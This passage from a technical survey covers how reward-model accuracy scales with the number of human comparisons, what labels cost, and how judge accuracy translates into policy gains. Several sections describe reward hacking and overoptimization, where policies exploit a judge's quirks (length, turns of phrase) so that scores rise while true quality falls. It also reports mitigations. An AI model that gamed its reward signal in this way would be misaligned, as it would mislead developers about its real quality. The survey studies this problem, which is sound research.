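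The developer plots accuracy against the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling covers the same distance along the axis. If every doubling raises accuracy by the same number of percentage points, the plot is a straight line.

Plotting accuracy against the number of comparisons, rather than its logarithm, can make a steady gain per doubling look like a plateau. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports the accuracy of a judge with 125 million parameters after training on 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of a dataset: 60.4%, 63.1%, 64.8%, 65.6% and 64.9%. The doubling from 10% to 20% added 2.7 points and the doubling from 20% to 40% added 2.5, which is almost a straight line on a logarithmic scale, although the paper describes the gains as tapering off beyond 30% to 40%. Only the result at 50% breaks the trend, and its drop of 0.7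 points could be noise between runs.

### What a doubling adds

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons between summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8.

If each doubling adds $g$ points, a gain of $\Delta$ points requires

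$$\text{comparisons needed} = \text{comparisons now} \times 2^{\Delta/g}$$

With $g = 1.1$, each further point multiplies the total by 1.88. The table starts from 64,000 comparisons.

| Points gained | Total comparisons | Added for this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,000 | 56,000 |
| 2 | 226,000 | 106,000 |
| 3 | 424,000 | 198,000 |
| 4 | 796,000 | 372,000 |
| 5 | 1.5 million | 699,000 |

Gaining five more points therefore takes about 23 times the original data. Stiennon and colleagues report that annotators spent thousands of hours on their training set. Even if they spent only 2,000, five more points would take another 45,000 hours at the same labeling speed.

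Over the ranges tested, adding comparisons improved accuracy less than enlarging the model. Doubling the number of comparisons three times added about 3 points, while going from the smallest model to the largest, a little over six doublings, added about 11. Doubling the model's size therefore improved accuracy about as much as tripling the number of comparisons.

A small error in the gain per doubling greatly changes the estimate. Suppose the accuracy at each of the four subset sizes varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a point. A fitted gain of 1.1 points per doubling then has a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.5. Gaining the next point could take from 36,000 to 118,000 more comparisons, and gaining five points could take 10 to 190 times as much data. Repeated runs at each size narrow the range and need only computing time, so they are worth doing before buying labels.

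### Why the line has to bend

Accuracy can't follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale indefinitely, because it can't exceed 100%, and errors in the test labels keep the measured score well below that. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all their data, was already approaching the accuracy of a single annotator.

The developer should therefore also fit a curve that levels off, such as

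$$A(n) = A_{\max} - B\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $A(n)$ is the accuracy with $n$ comparisons, $A_{\max}$ is the level the curve approaches, and $B$ and $\alpha$ set how far below that level it starts and how fast it closes the gap. Each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining gap, so the gains shrink.

The two curves can fit the same data almost equally well. Suppose a judge scores 66.7% with 8,000 comparisons and 70.0% with 64,000. A straight line between these points rises by 1.1 points per doubling. A curve that levels off at 76% can pass through the same two points and differ from the line by less than 0.2 points at 16,000 and 32,000 comparisons, which is too small for most tests to detect. The line and the curve diverge quickly beyond 64,000 comparisons, where there is no data.

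| Target accuracy | Total comparisons, straight line | Total comparisons, levelling off at 76% |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 120,000 | 152,000 |
| 72% | 226,000 | 438,000 |
| 73% | 424,000 | 1.7 million |
| 75% | 1.5 million | 315 million |

The two curves give similar enough estimates to plan for a one-point gain, but their estimates for a five-point gain differ by a factor of about 200, and we can't tell from the existing data which is right. A developer should extrapolate by one doubling of the number of comparisons, or two at most, then buy those comparisons and fit both curves again.

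Other levelling-off formulas have more adjustable values and need more data points. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) fits 492 learning curves for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The adjustable values in its formula are a floor, a ceiling, a steepness and the number of examples that gives half the total gain. The paper fits this formula only to curves with at least five dataset sizes. It treats a curve as flat if the fitted gain across the measured range is below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 68 curves were flat by this rule. The rule is sensible for judges too, because a fit to a nearly flat curve can produce almost any estimate of how much more data is needed.

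### How well the rule has held up

The accuracy of Anthropic's 2022 judges rose in a roughly straight line as either the data or the model grew. The trend was steadier for helpfulness or harmlessness comparisons alone than for a mixture of the two. The patterns were more complicated on some other data, including the summary comparisons.

In 2023, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons of its own, roughly 22 times as many as the summary project, and its judges' accuracy had still not levelled off. However, each weekly batch covered answers from newer versions of the chatbot, so the data became more varied as well as larger. Some of the later improvement may have come from this variety, in which case the same number of extra comparisons of old answers would have helped less.

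The gain per doubling also depends on the dataset. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained judges with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. The gain was largest on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where each doubling added 2.4 to 4.7 points, depending on the model. On every dataset, larger models gained less from a doubling than smaller ones.

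The next table shows how much this matters, using the straight-line rule and starting from 64,000 comparisons. The 0.5 in the first row is an illustrative value for a slow dataset.

| Gain per doubling | Extra comparisons for one point | Data needed for five points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 192,000 | 1,024 times as much |
| 1.1 points | 56,000 | 23 times |
| 2.4 points | 21,000 | 4.2 times |
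| 4.7 points | 10,000 | 2.1 times |

If a developer uses the summary project's figure of 1.1, the estimate of comparisons needed could easily be several times too high or too low for a one-point gain, and much further off for a five-point gain.

Shen and colleagues also tested the judges on RewardBench, whose questions came from outside the training data. Training on more comparisons often made no difference to the RewardBench score and sometimes lowered it. In one case, 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF were more useful than 140,000 from Anthropic's collection. A learning curve measured on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data therefore estimates the value of more data only for that kind of pair. The developer also needs a curve measured on the tasks where the judge will be used.

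#### Fifteen million forum votes

The largest test of the rule used votes from public forums instead of paid annotators. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, paired answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and marked the one with more net votes as better. They trained judges with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million such pairs and tracked the pairwise loss on 12 tests, which fell into three groups with different trends:

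| Kind of test | What happened as the data grew |
|---|---|
| Adversarial: spotting answers with planted errors, or polished answers that miss the point | Loss fell steadily for every size of judge |
| Objective: choosing the correct answer in mathematics, programming or science | Loss fell on all the tests for the 72B judge, on a few for the 7B judge and on none for the 1.5B judge |
| Subjective: predicting the preferences of people or of GPT-4 | Loss soon stopped falling, and sometimes rose |

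The 7-billion-parameter judge's loss on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and one of the programming tests went up as the training data grew. A developer who saw only that judge's curve would conclude that comparisons don't help on hard questions, even though a larger judge learned from the same data.

Wang and colleagues suspect that part of the subjective result comes from style. As training went on, their judges relied less on length and formatting, while some test labels still favoured longer answers. After they adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter judge did better than the 7-billion one, but more training data still didn't help, and they could not explain why.

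Splitting the pairs by answer length shows where the later data improved the judge. When the better answer was longer, the judge picked it 82% of the time very early in training and hardly improved afterwards. When the better answer was shorter, its accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Most of the later progress was therefore on pairs where picking the longer answer is wrong. An average over both kinds of pair would hide this, so accuracy may still be rising on the pairs a developer cares about even when the overall curve looks nearly flat.

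Two other findings limit how far such curves can be trusted. The largest judge's training loss dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs, which no smooth curve fitted to the earlier losses would have predicted. The source of the pairs also mattered as much as their number. Judges trained on 800,000 pairs from a single forum scored 84.4% on RewardBench when the pairs came from StackExchange, 77.0% when they came from Reddit and 69.0% when they came from Quora.

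Forum votes can also reduce the number of paid comparisons a judge needs. Wang and colleagues further trained 7-billion-parameter judges, with and without the forum training, on existing preference datasets. On OffsetBias, a test with well-written but wrong answers, the judge with forum training reached 86.6% after 7,000 comparisons, while a judge without it reached 83.4% after 800,000. On GPQA, the forum training made almost no difference at this model size.

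#### When millions of pairs add nothing

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, added 12 million unchecked pairs from public sources to a set of about 80,000 carefully chosen ones. The resulting judge was no better than the one trained on the original set, although the rule from the summary project would predict a gain of about 8 points from seven doublings of the data.

Accuracy kept rising when the labels were checked. Annotators verified a small part of the data, language models labelled similar pairs using the verified ones as examples, and trained judges filtered the rest. With about 290,000 of these pairs, an 8-billion-parameter judge beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues estimate that humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. The logarithmic rule assumes that new comparisons are as good as the old ones, so this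 result doesn't disprove it, but it does show that the rule's predictions depend heavily on that assumption.

### Whether harder tasks gain more slowly

No 2026 study seems to plot a judge's accuracy against the number of comparisons separately for easy and hard tasks. The closest recent work, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), instead varies the judge's size and training method. Its judges of creative writing had 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and were all trained on the same set of about 21,800 pairs of stories. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict was 60.0% accurate before training, 64.7% when trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning and 83.2% when trained with reinforcement learning. The labels came from a larger judge and are probably easier to learn than people's choices. Even so, a learning curve drawn with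 a poor training method can badly underestimate the accuracy that the existing comparisons make possible.

The judges that Wang and colleagues trained without forum votes provide some evidence on difficulty. The table shows accuracy on checkable pairs from the mathematics test MATH and from GPQA for judges trained on about 7,000 comparisons and for those trained on about 800,000, a little under seven doublings. Guessing scores 50%.

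| Test and size of judge | 7,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 7B | 71.0% | 79.0% | 1.2 points |
| MATH, 72B | 69.9% | 79.4% | 1.4 points |
| GPQA, 7B | 56.3% | 57.3% | 0.2 points |
| GPQA, 72B | 57.7% | 62.5% | 0.7 points |

If the 7-billion-parameter judge kept improving on GPQA at the same rate, one more point would take roughly 80 times the data, while the larger judge would need less than three times the data. This fits the earlier evidence that a judge is less reliable at identifying correct answers to questions it can't solve, since preference labels don't add much scientific knowledge. These estimates are rough because the two sets of human comparisons differ in content as well as size, and the larger set may simply contain more mathematics.

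More data can also help most on hard pairs when the difficulty comes from misleading style. Liu and colleagues tested their judges on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer in a "hard" pair has the more attractive style. They had set aside about 14 million pairs whose labels looked wrong. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in these pairs and added them to the 26 million already in use, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 93.5% on hard pairs and from 97.0% to 97.6% on easy ones. Accuracy on easy pairs had little room to improve. On hard pairs, the extra examples seem to have made the judge rely less on style.

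Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to how much data a judge needs. The study of probes even concludes that what mattered was whether the training examples covered the test cases, though a probe is much simpler than a judge. A developer can get the missing curve from the training runs already described by scoring each judge separately at each level of difficulty. If accuracy on the hard level stays flat while the average rises, more comparisons of the same kind are unlikely to improve accuracy on hard tasks.

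### What the comparisons cost

The price of a label depends mostly on how long it takes to produce. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.083 per label for short TikTok comments, with workers on the Prolific platform paid £9 an hour. At that wage, the price covers about 25 seconds per comment. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowd labels for one example cost £0.41 with fees, or roughly $0.18 per label. Neither task involved comparing two long answers, so these prices are a lower limit for that kind of comparison.

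Liu and colleagues estimate that comparing a pair of chatbot answers costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes. The cost estimate may be low because some of the researchers annotated without pay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of $2 to $5 per comparison, with three annotators on each pair, but cites no source.

Experts take far longer to judge professional work. In *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real occupational tasks, experts took over an hour on average to compare finished pieces of work. The table assumes one hour per comparison at $50, an illustrative rate and not a published one. The other rows use the prices above, and every row uses the summary project's gain of 1.1 points per doubling from 64,000 comparisons.

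| Kind of label | Price per comparison | One more point | Five more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short crowd label | $0.083 | $4,700 | $119,000 |
| Chatbot answers, Liu and colleagues | $0.10–0.70 | $5,600–39,000 | $143,000–1 million |
| Chatbot answers, three annotators | $2–5 | $112,000–281,000 | $2.9–7.2 million |
| Expert comparison, one hour | $50 | $2.8 million | $72 million |

Paying for more comparisons makes the judge more accurate. How much this helps the policy is a separate question, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies with 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

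Actual contracts are of a similar size. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert puts a typical contract for several batches of human data at about $500,000, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives figures of hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. At $2 to $5 each, $500,000 buys 100,000 to 250,000 comparisons. Adding these to an existing 64,000 would raise accuracy by about 1.5 to 2.5 points under the same rule. Lambert also says developers discard much of the first batches while they work out what they want, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

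Time can be a tighter limit than money. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 annotators, who together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that pace, the 56,000 comparisons needed for one more point would take 19 to 28 weeks, and five points would take 9 to 14 years. If each comparison took an hour, one expert working full-time would need about 28 years to complete the 56,000.

#### Paying for labels that don't reach the training set

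Developers discard many of the labels they buy. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports what this cost in a task where people decided whether "they" meant one person or several. Crowd labels cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers paid every worker and kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Labels from local students had a higher initial price, $68.75 per 100 examples, but cost less per usable example.

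Researchers also discard some of the labels they collect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) excluded 22% of samples because annotators disagreed too much to show a clear preference. *ResponseRank* used data with two expert and two crowd labels for each pair, and left out the 26% of labels that were ties. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used three to five annotators for each sample and kept the three labels that agreed best.

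Harder tasks increase these losses. The guide with the $2 to $5 estimate recommends discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. With three annotators, a two-to-one split is only 67%, so the rule keeps unanimous pairs and nothing else. If two annotators agree with probability $a$, then

$$\text{share of pairs with three matching labels} = \frac{3a-1}{2}$$

At 73% agreement, the rate in the summary project, the rule keeps 60% of pairs. At the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and annotators, it would keep only 44%, so each kept pair would cost more than twice as much as a collected one. The rule also removes mostly close or difficult pairs, so the developer trains on easier comparisons than it paid to collect. Stiennon and colleagues found that labels their annotators were less sure of were less useful than the others but still worth keeping.

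#### How difficulty multiplies the bill

A label from a less accurate annotator also contains less information. If all errors are random and a developer wants the majority to be right on 95% of pairs, five votes per pair are enough when each annotator is right 84% of the time. The developer needs nine votes when annotators are right 75% of the time, and about 65 when they are right 60% of the time. On questions about long passages, Wen and colleagues' evaluators were right just under 60% of the time even before the policy's training.

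Training a judge also depends on errors cancelling out. If it takes 13 labels at 60% accuracy to match one at 84%, the judge needs about 830,000 of the less accurate labels to match what it learned from 64,000 of the better ones. The next point then takes another 730,000 labels, even if the gain per doubling is unchanged.

That gain may also be smaller on hard tasks. For the 72-billion-parameter judge above, it was about half as large on GPQA as on MATH. If an ordinary comparison takes two minutes at $25 an hour and each doubling adds 1.1 points, the next point after 64,000 comparisons costs about $47,000. If a hard comparison takes an expert an hour at $50 and each doubling adds 0.55 points, the next point from the same start takes 162,000 more comparisons and costs about $8 million. The annotators' time and pay account for a factor of 60 in this roughly 170-fold increase, and the smaller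 gain per doubling accounts for a factor of about 3. Helping experts reach the same verdicts in less time could therefore save more than making the judge learn faster.

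## How much a better judge improves the model trained on it

More comparisons make the judge more accurate, but a more accurate judge does not reliably produce a better policy, which is the developer's goal. Training against the same judge can improve a policy or make it worse, depending on how strongly the training optimizes for the judge's scores. A policy can also improve more slowly with a more accurate judge than with a less accurate one.

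### True quality rises, then falls

Using people to measure how much a better judge improves a model would require fresh labels at many points in every training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used these labels to train smaller judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized policies against each judge and tracked both the judge's score and the gold score.

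The judge's score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This is overoptimization. Two formulas fit the gold score well, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $R$ as the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast true quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and the fitted formula correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

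The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the largest gain is 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, or picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to zero at a KL divergence of 25. If a better judge halved $\beta$, picking the best of 1,400 answers would give a gain of 1.9 instead of 1.25. The new peak gain would be 2.5, but reaching it would require choosing among about 200 billion answers. A better judge therefore raises the gain at a given amount of optimization and allows more optimization before the gain starts to fall.

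Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers moving outside the range the judge saw in training. For example, a judge that learned from answers in which longer was better will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random errors in the judge's scores can't explain the fall. If each score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting high scores would partly select for noise, so true quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would still rise.

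In reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Policies with the same KL divergence had the same gold score with or without the penalty, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings. The fall also occurs in methods without a separate judge, such as direct preference optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

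More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes through the same comparisons didn't improve it.

### A law for the number of comparisons

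Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed the missing formula in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their simplified setting has a fixed set of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. Annotators make $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, which are chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the future prompt.

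The starting policy picks a suitable answer without knowing its reward, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the starting policy can't exceed a budget $K$. Its average gain over $\mu$, written $\Delta$, then satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit, so extra comparisons can't help a policy that has used up its KL budget, and further optimization can't help one that has run out of information.

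The table shows the bound for $p = 0.01$ and unlimited $K$. The third column shows how rare an answer that good would be among random ones, and the last shows the smallest $K$ at which the comparisons become the limiting factor.

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain | An answer this good is one in | KL budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.26σ | 1,800 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 3.90σ | 21,000 | 7.6 |
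| 1 million | 4.45σ | 230,000 | 9.9 |

The first tenfold increase in comparisons adds 0.64σ to the model's gain, and the second adds 0.55σ. Making full use of more comparisons also requires generating more answers. With best-of-N, the developer would need to choose among about 550 answers for 10,000 comparisons and about 54,000 for a million.

#### Why the bound holds

The proof derives one limit from the KL budget and another from the number of comparisons.

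For the KL budget, it uses a standard inequality. The average of any quantity $f$ under the trained policy is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the starting policy. Let $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen answer and $t$ is any positive number. The starting policy's rewards are ordinary draws from the normal distribution, for which the average of $e^f$ is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Therefore

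$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The policy has no information about the rest, which are worth $\mu$ on average, so it can't do better than pick the best suitable answer that annotators compared. Let $Z$ be that answer's lead over $\mu$, or zero if no such answer beats $\mu$. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over the suitable compared answers, so the average of $e^{tZ}$ is at most $(1+2pM)e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms gives the same inequality as before, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, and the same choice of $t$ finishes the proof.

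The logarithm appears because the best of many random draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5σ above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5σ, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2σ.

#### How close a policy can get

A bound is useful only if something comes near it. Aouad and colleagues construct a case that does, by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and comparing every pair, which reveals their full ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable answer. For very large $M$ and $K$, the gain is at least

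$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

up to a factor that approaches 1. The logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half the logarithm of $M$, so the two bounds end up within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of each other. The same holds when labels contain Bradley–Terry noise. But the guarantee applies only when $p\sqrt{2M}$ is at least 4, which takes 80,000 comparisons when $p = 0.01$.

With less data, the upper bound can be very loose. For best-of-16, the KL budget of 1.8 limits the gain to 1.9σ, and the formula implies that about 260 comparisons contain enough information to reach that limit. But Gao and colleagues' judges had learned almost nothing from that many. The bound allows a policy to use all the information in the data, while a real judge first has to learn what a good answer looks like.

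The simplified world also leaves out most of what makes a learned judge useful. Its rewards are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A real judge can learn that unsupported claims are bad and apply this to new text. The formula represents such learning only through $p$, the overlap between the answers that suit different prompts, and nobody has measured $p$. The table's figures therefore show how slowly the limit grows but aren't suitable as forecasts.

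#### Testing the law

To see whether real judges follow the same curve, Aouad and colleagues trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and used a gold reward model with 70 billion. They had a 4-billion-parameter model answer each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena 600 times and split each prompt's answers into 300 pairs. Training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-N, with $N$ up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score each judge reached. They repeated the test with tilting, which gives high-scoring answers more weight instead of picking one and approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

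They then fitted four curves to the peaks. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation each curve explains, for four of their ten settings. In the settings with noisy labels, 34% of labels contradicted the gold model's ranking.

| Judge, labels and method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
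| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ much less well. The two fit almost equally well for the smallest judge, and $\log M$ fits slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger judges with exact labels, statistical tests favour $\sqrt{\log M}$.

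Whether the gain follows $\log M$ or $\sqrt{\log M}$ matters little when buying the next batch of comparisons. If both curves pass through the same results at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, going on to 3 million would add 37% of the gain made over that range under $\log M$, and 30% under $\sqrt{\log M}$. On either curve, each tenfold increase in data adds about as much improvement as the last or somewhat less, much like the slow rise in judge accuracy with each doubling.

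Each curve was fitted with its own starting level and slope, so the fits test the shape of the law but not its size. They also use the best $N$ for each judge, which the researchers chose using the gold score. A developer has no gold score and will usually choose an $N$ that is too small or too large. The researchers increased $M$ only by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons each, so the experiment doesn't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would add.

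A gold model labelled all the comparisons, and it can't reproduce the mistakes that human annotators share. The experiment also didn't update a policy's parameters, since best-of-N and tilting only choose among answers that the starting model had already written. The pairs to compare in this setting are fixed in advance, whereas a developer can collect comparisons during training and choose them based on what the judge has already learned.

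### Collecting comparisons during training

That last omission could be large. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compared several ways of using the same number of labels to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. In the ordinary offline method, the researchers collected all the comparisons on the starting policy's answers before training. In the online method, they updated both the judge and the policy after every 64 comparisons. Their best version also estimated how uncertain the judge was about each answer and used this to choose which two answers to compare.

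This version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline method's result with 200,000. The training signal is the judge's predicted chance that an answer beats its rival, minus one half. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to this signal. Without the constant, online training collapsed after some number of batches unless they slowed it down.

Gao and colleagues' formula suggests one reason why fresh comparisons help. If a developer splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and retrains the judge before each, the gain from reinforcement learning rises by $\beta d\log k$, provided that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across rounds. Each round starts with a judge trained on comparisons of the current policy's answers, which delays the point where the gain starts to fall.

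Ten times as much data improves the model only a little, so a tenfold saving in labels is a smaller gain in quality than it sounds. The same reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, also supplied the labels and determined how often the trained policy beat the original. If the policy learned to exploit that model's quirks, this would show up as progress in the measured result. Asghari and colleagues expect a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but they extrapolated that figure from experiments with at most 200,000.

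### When the policy stops gaining

Reinforcement learning often improves a model less than best-of-N results would lead one to expect. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained judges and policies with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, mostly on reasoning tasks. More training data for the judge improved best-of-N results on mathematics, and new questions helped more than extra solutions to the same questions. But policies trained by reinforcement learning gained much less than best-of-N did with the same judge.

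Enlarging the judge helped a little. A 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7% on five tests before reinforcement learning, 52.3% after training with a judge of its own size, and 53.5% with a 32-billion-parameter judge. But the policy trained with the smaller judge did better on a test of general conversation. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger judge had fitted the noise in human preferences. Larger policies also gained less from the 32-billion-parameter judge, with an average improvement on reasoning tasks of 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

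Hou and colleagues also trained a policy on more than 200,000 prompts. The judge's scores for it rose throughout training, but its test results improved quickly at first and then barely changed. A developer can therefore run short of useful training signal even with plenty of these prompts, which need no human labels.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw this on a larger scale at ByteDance. They added 5 million new prompts to an existing million and got no improvement. Test results peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. The judge rated the policy's answer above a reference answer on about 90% of the new prompts. When the researchers read such answers, they found that many were worse than the references and had scored well because of particular turns of phrase.

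They then kept only the 10% of new prompts on which the policy scored lowest, where it had found fewer such tricks, and moved programming and mathematics to the start of training. The two changes raised a large model's score with human evaluators from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts lowered the overall result, because the extra prompts gave the policy more opportunities to exploit the judge than to learn.

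How long a policy kept improving depended on the kind of judge. On tasks that a program could check, test results rose throughout the run. With a generative judge that compared answers with a known correct one, they rose until about step 2,800. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, or a generative judge whose reference was the best of several model-written answers, they rose until about step 2,100. The tasks also differed, so the judges may not explain the whole difference, but the order is what Gao and colleagues' curves would predict. One benefit of a judge that is harder to exploit is that training can continue to improve the policy for longer.

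### What a point of accuracy is worth

If a judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then the judge's accuracy determines how much a policy gains from it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) makes this simple assumption, and its equations link accuracy to the share of any rise in the judge's score that reflects a real improvement. For best-of-N, the same assumption implies that a judge that is right on a share $a$ of random pairs of the policy's answers delivers $\sin(\pi(a-\tfrac12))$ of the gain from a perfect judge.

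| Judge's accuracy | Share of a perfect judge's gain | Added by one more point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 3.0 points |
| 70% | 59% | 2.5 points |
| 80% | 81% | 1.8 points |
| 90% | 95% | 0.9 points |

A model trained on a judge that is right only 70% of the time already gets more than half of the possible improvement, because selecting among many answers averages out some of the judge's mistakes. Each further point of accuracy improves the model less than the one before and takes more human comparisons.

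Real judges follow this pattern only roughly. Wen, Lou and colleagues built ten judges from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reversing different shares of the training labels. They used each judge in turn as the gold reward model for the other nine, and checked whether more accurate judges produced better policies. The rank correlation between judge accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean the two rankings always matched. Judges with similar accuracy, between about 70% and 80%, gave very different results under heavy optimization. True quality hardly fell with one gold model, but fell for nearly every judge with another.

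The correlation also depended on the subject of the pairs used to measure accuracy. For best-of-N on mathematics, accuracy on mathematical pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, programming or safety pairs. A judge's overall score is therefore a poor guide to what a policy will gain on hard problems in one subject. For reinforcement learning on mathematics, even accuracy on mathematical pairs was only weakly correlated with the outcome, at 0.15.

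#### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that a judge can be too accurate to train the best model. They trained small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions, using judges of relevance, factuality and completeness saved at different stages of the judges' training. On all three qualities, the best models were trained with moderately accurate judges.

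The evidence for a general rule is weak. Three other reward models assessed the policies, but they were right only 70% to 78% of the time, hardly better than the best judges being tested. When researchers try many judges of middling accuracy and few at the top, the best result will also often come from a middling judge by luck. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one kind of judge and only T5 policies.

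#### Why an accurate judge can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a sounder reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on how a judge orders answers, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between their scores. If a judge scores three answers at 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, in the right order, its accuracy is 100%, but training on those scores moves the policy almost no closer to the best answer.

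The relevant measure is reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores over answers the current policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. For a simplified kind of policy, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate judge can raise true quality arbitrarily slowly, while training with a judge that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise it quickly if that judge scores one very good answer far above the rest.

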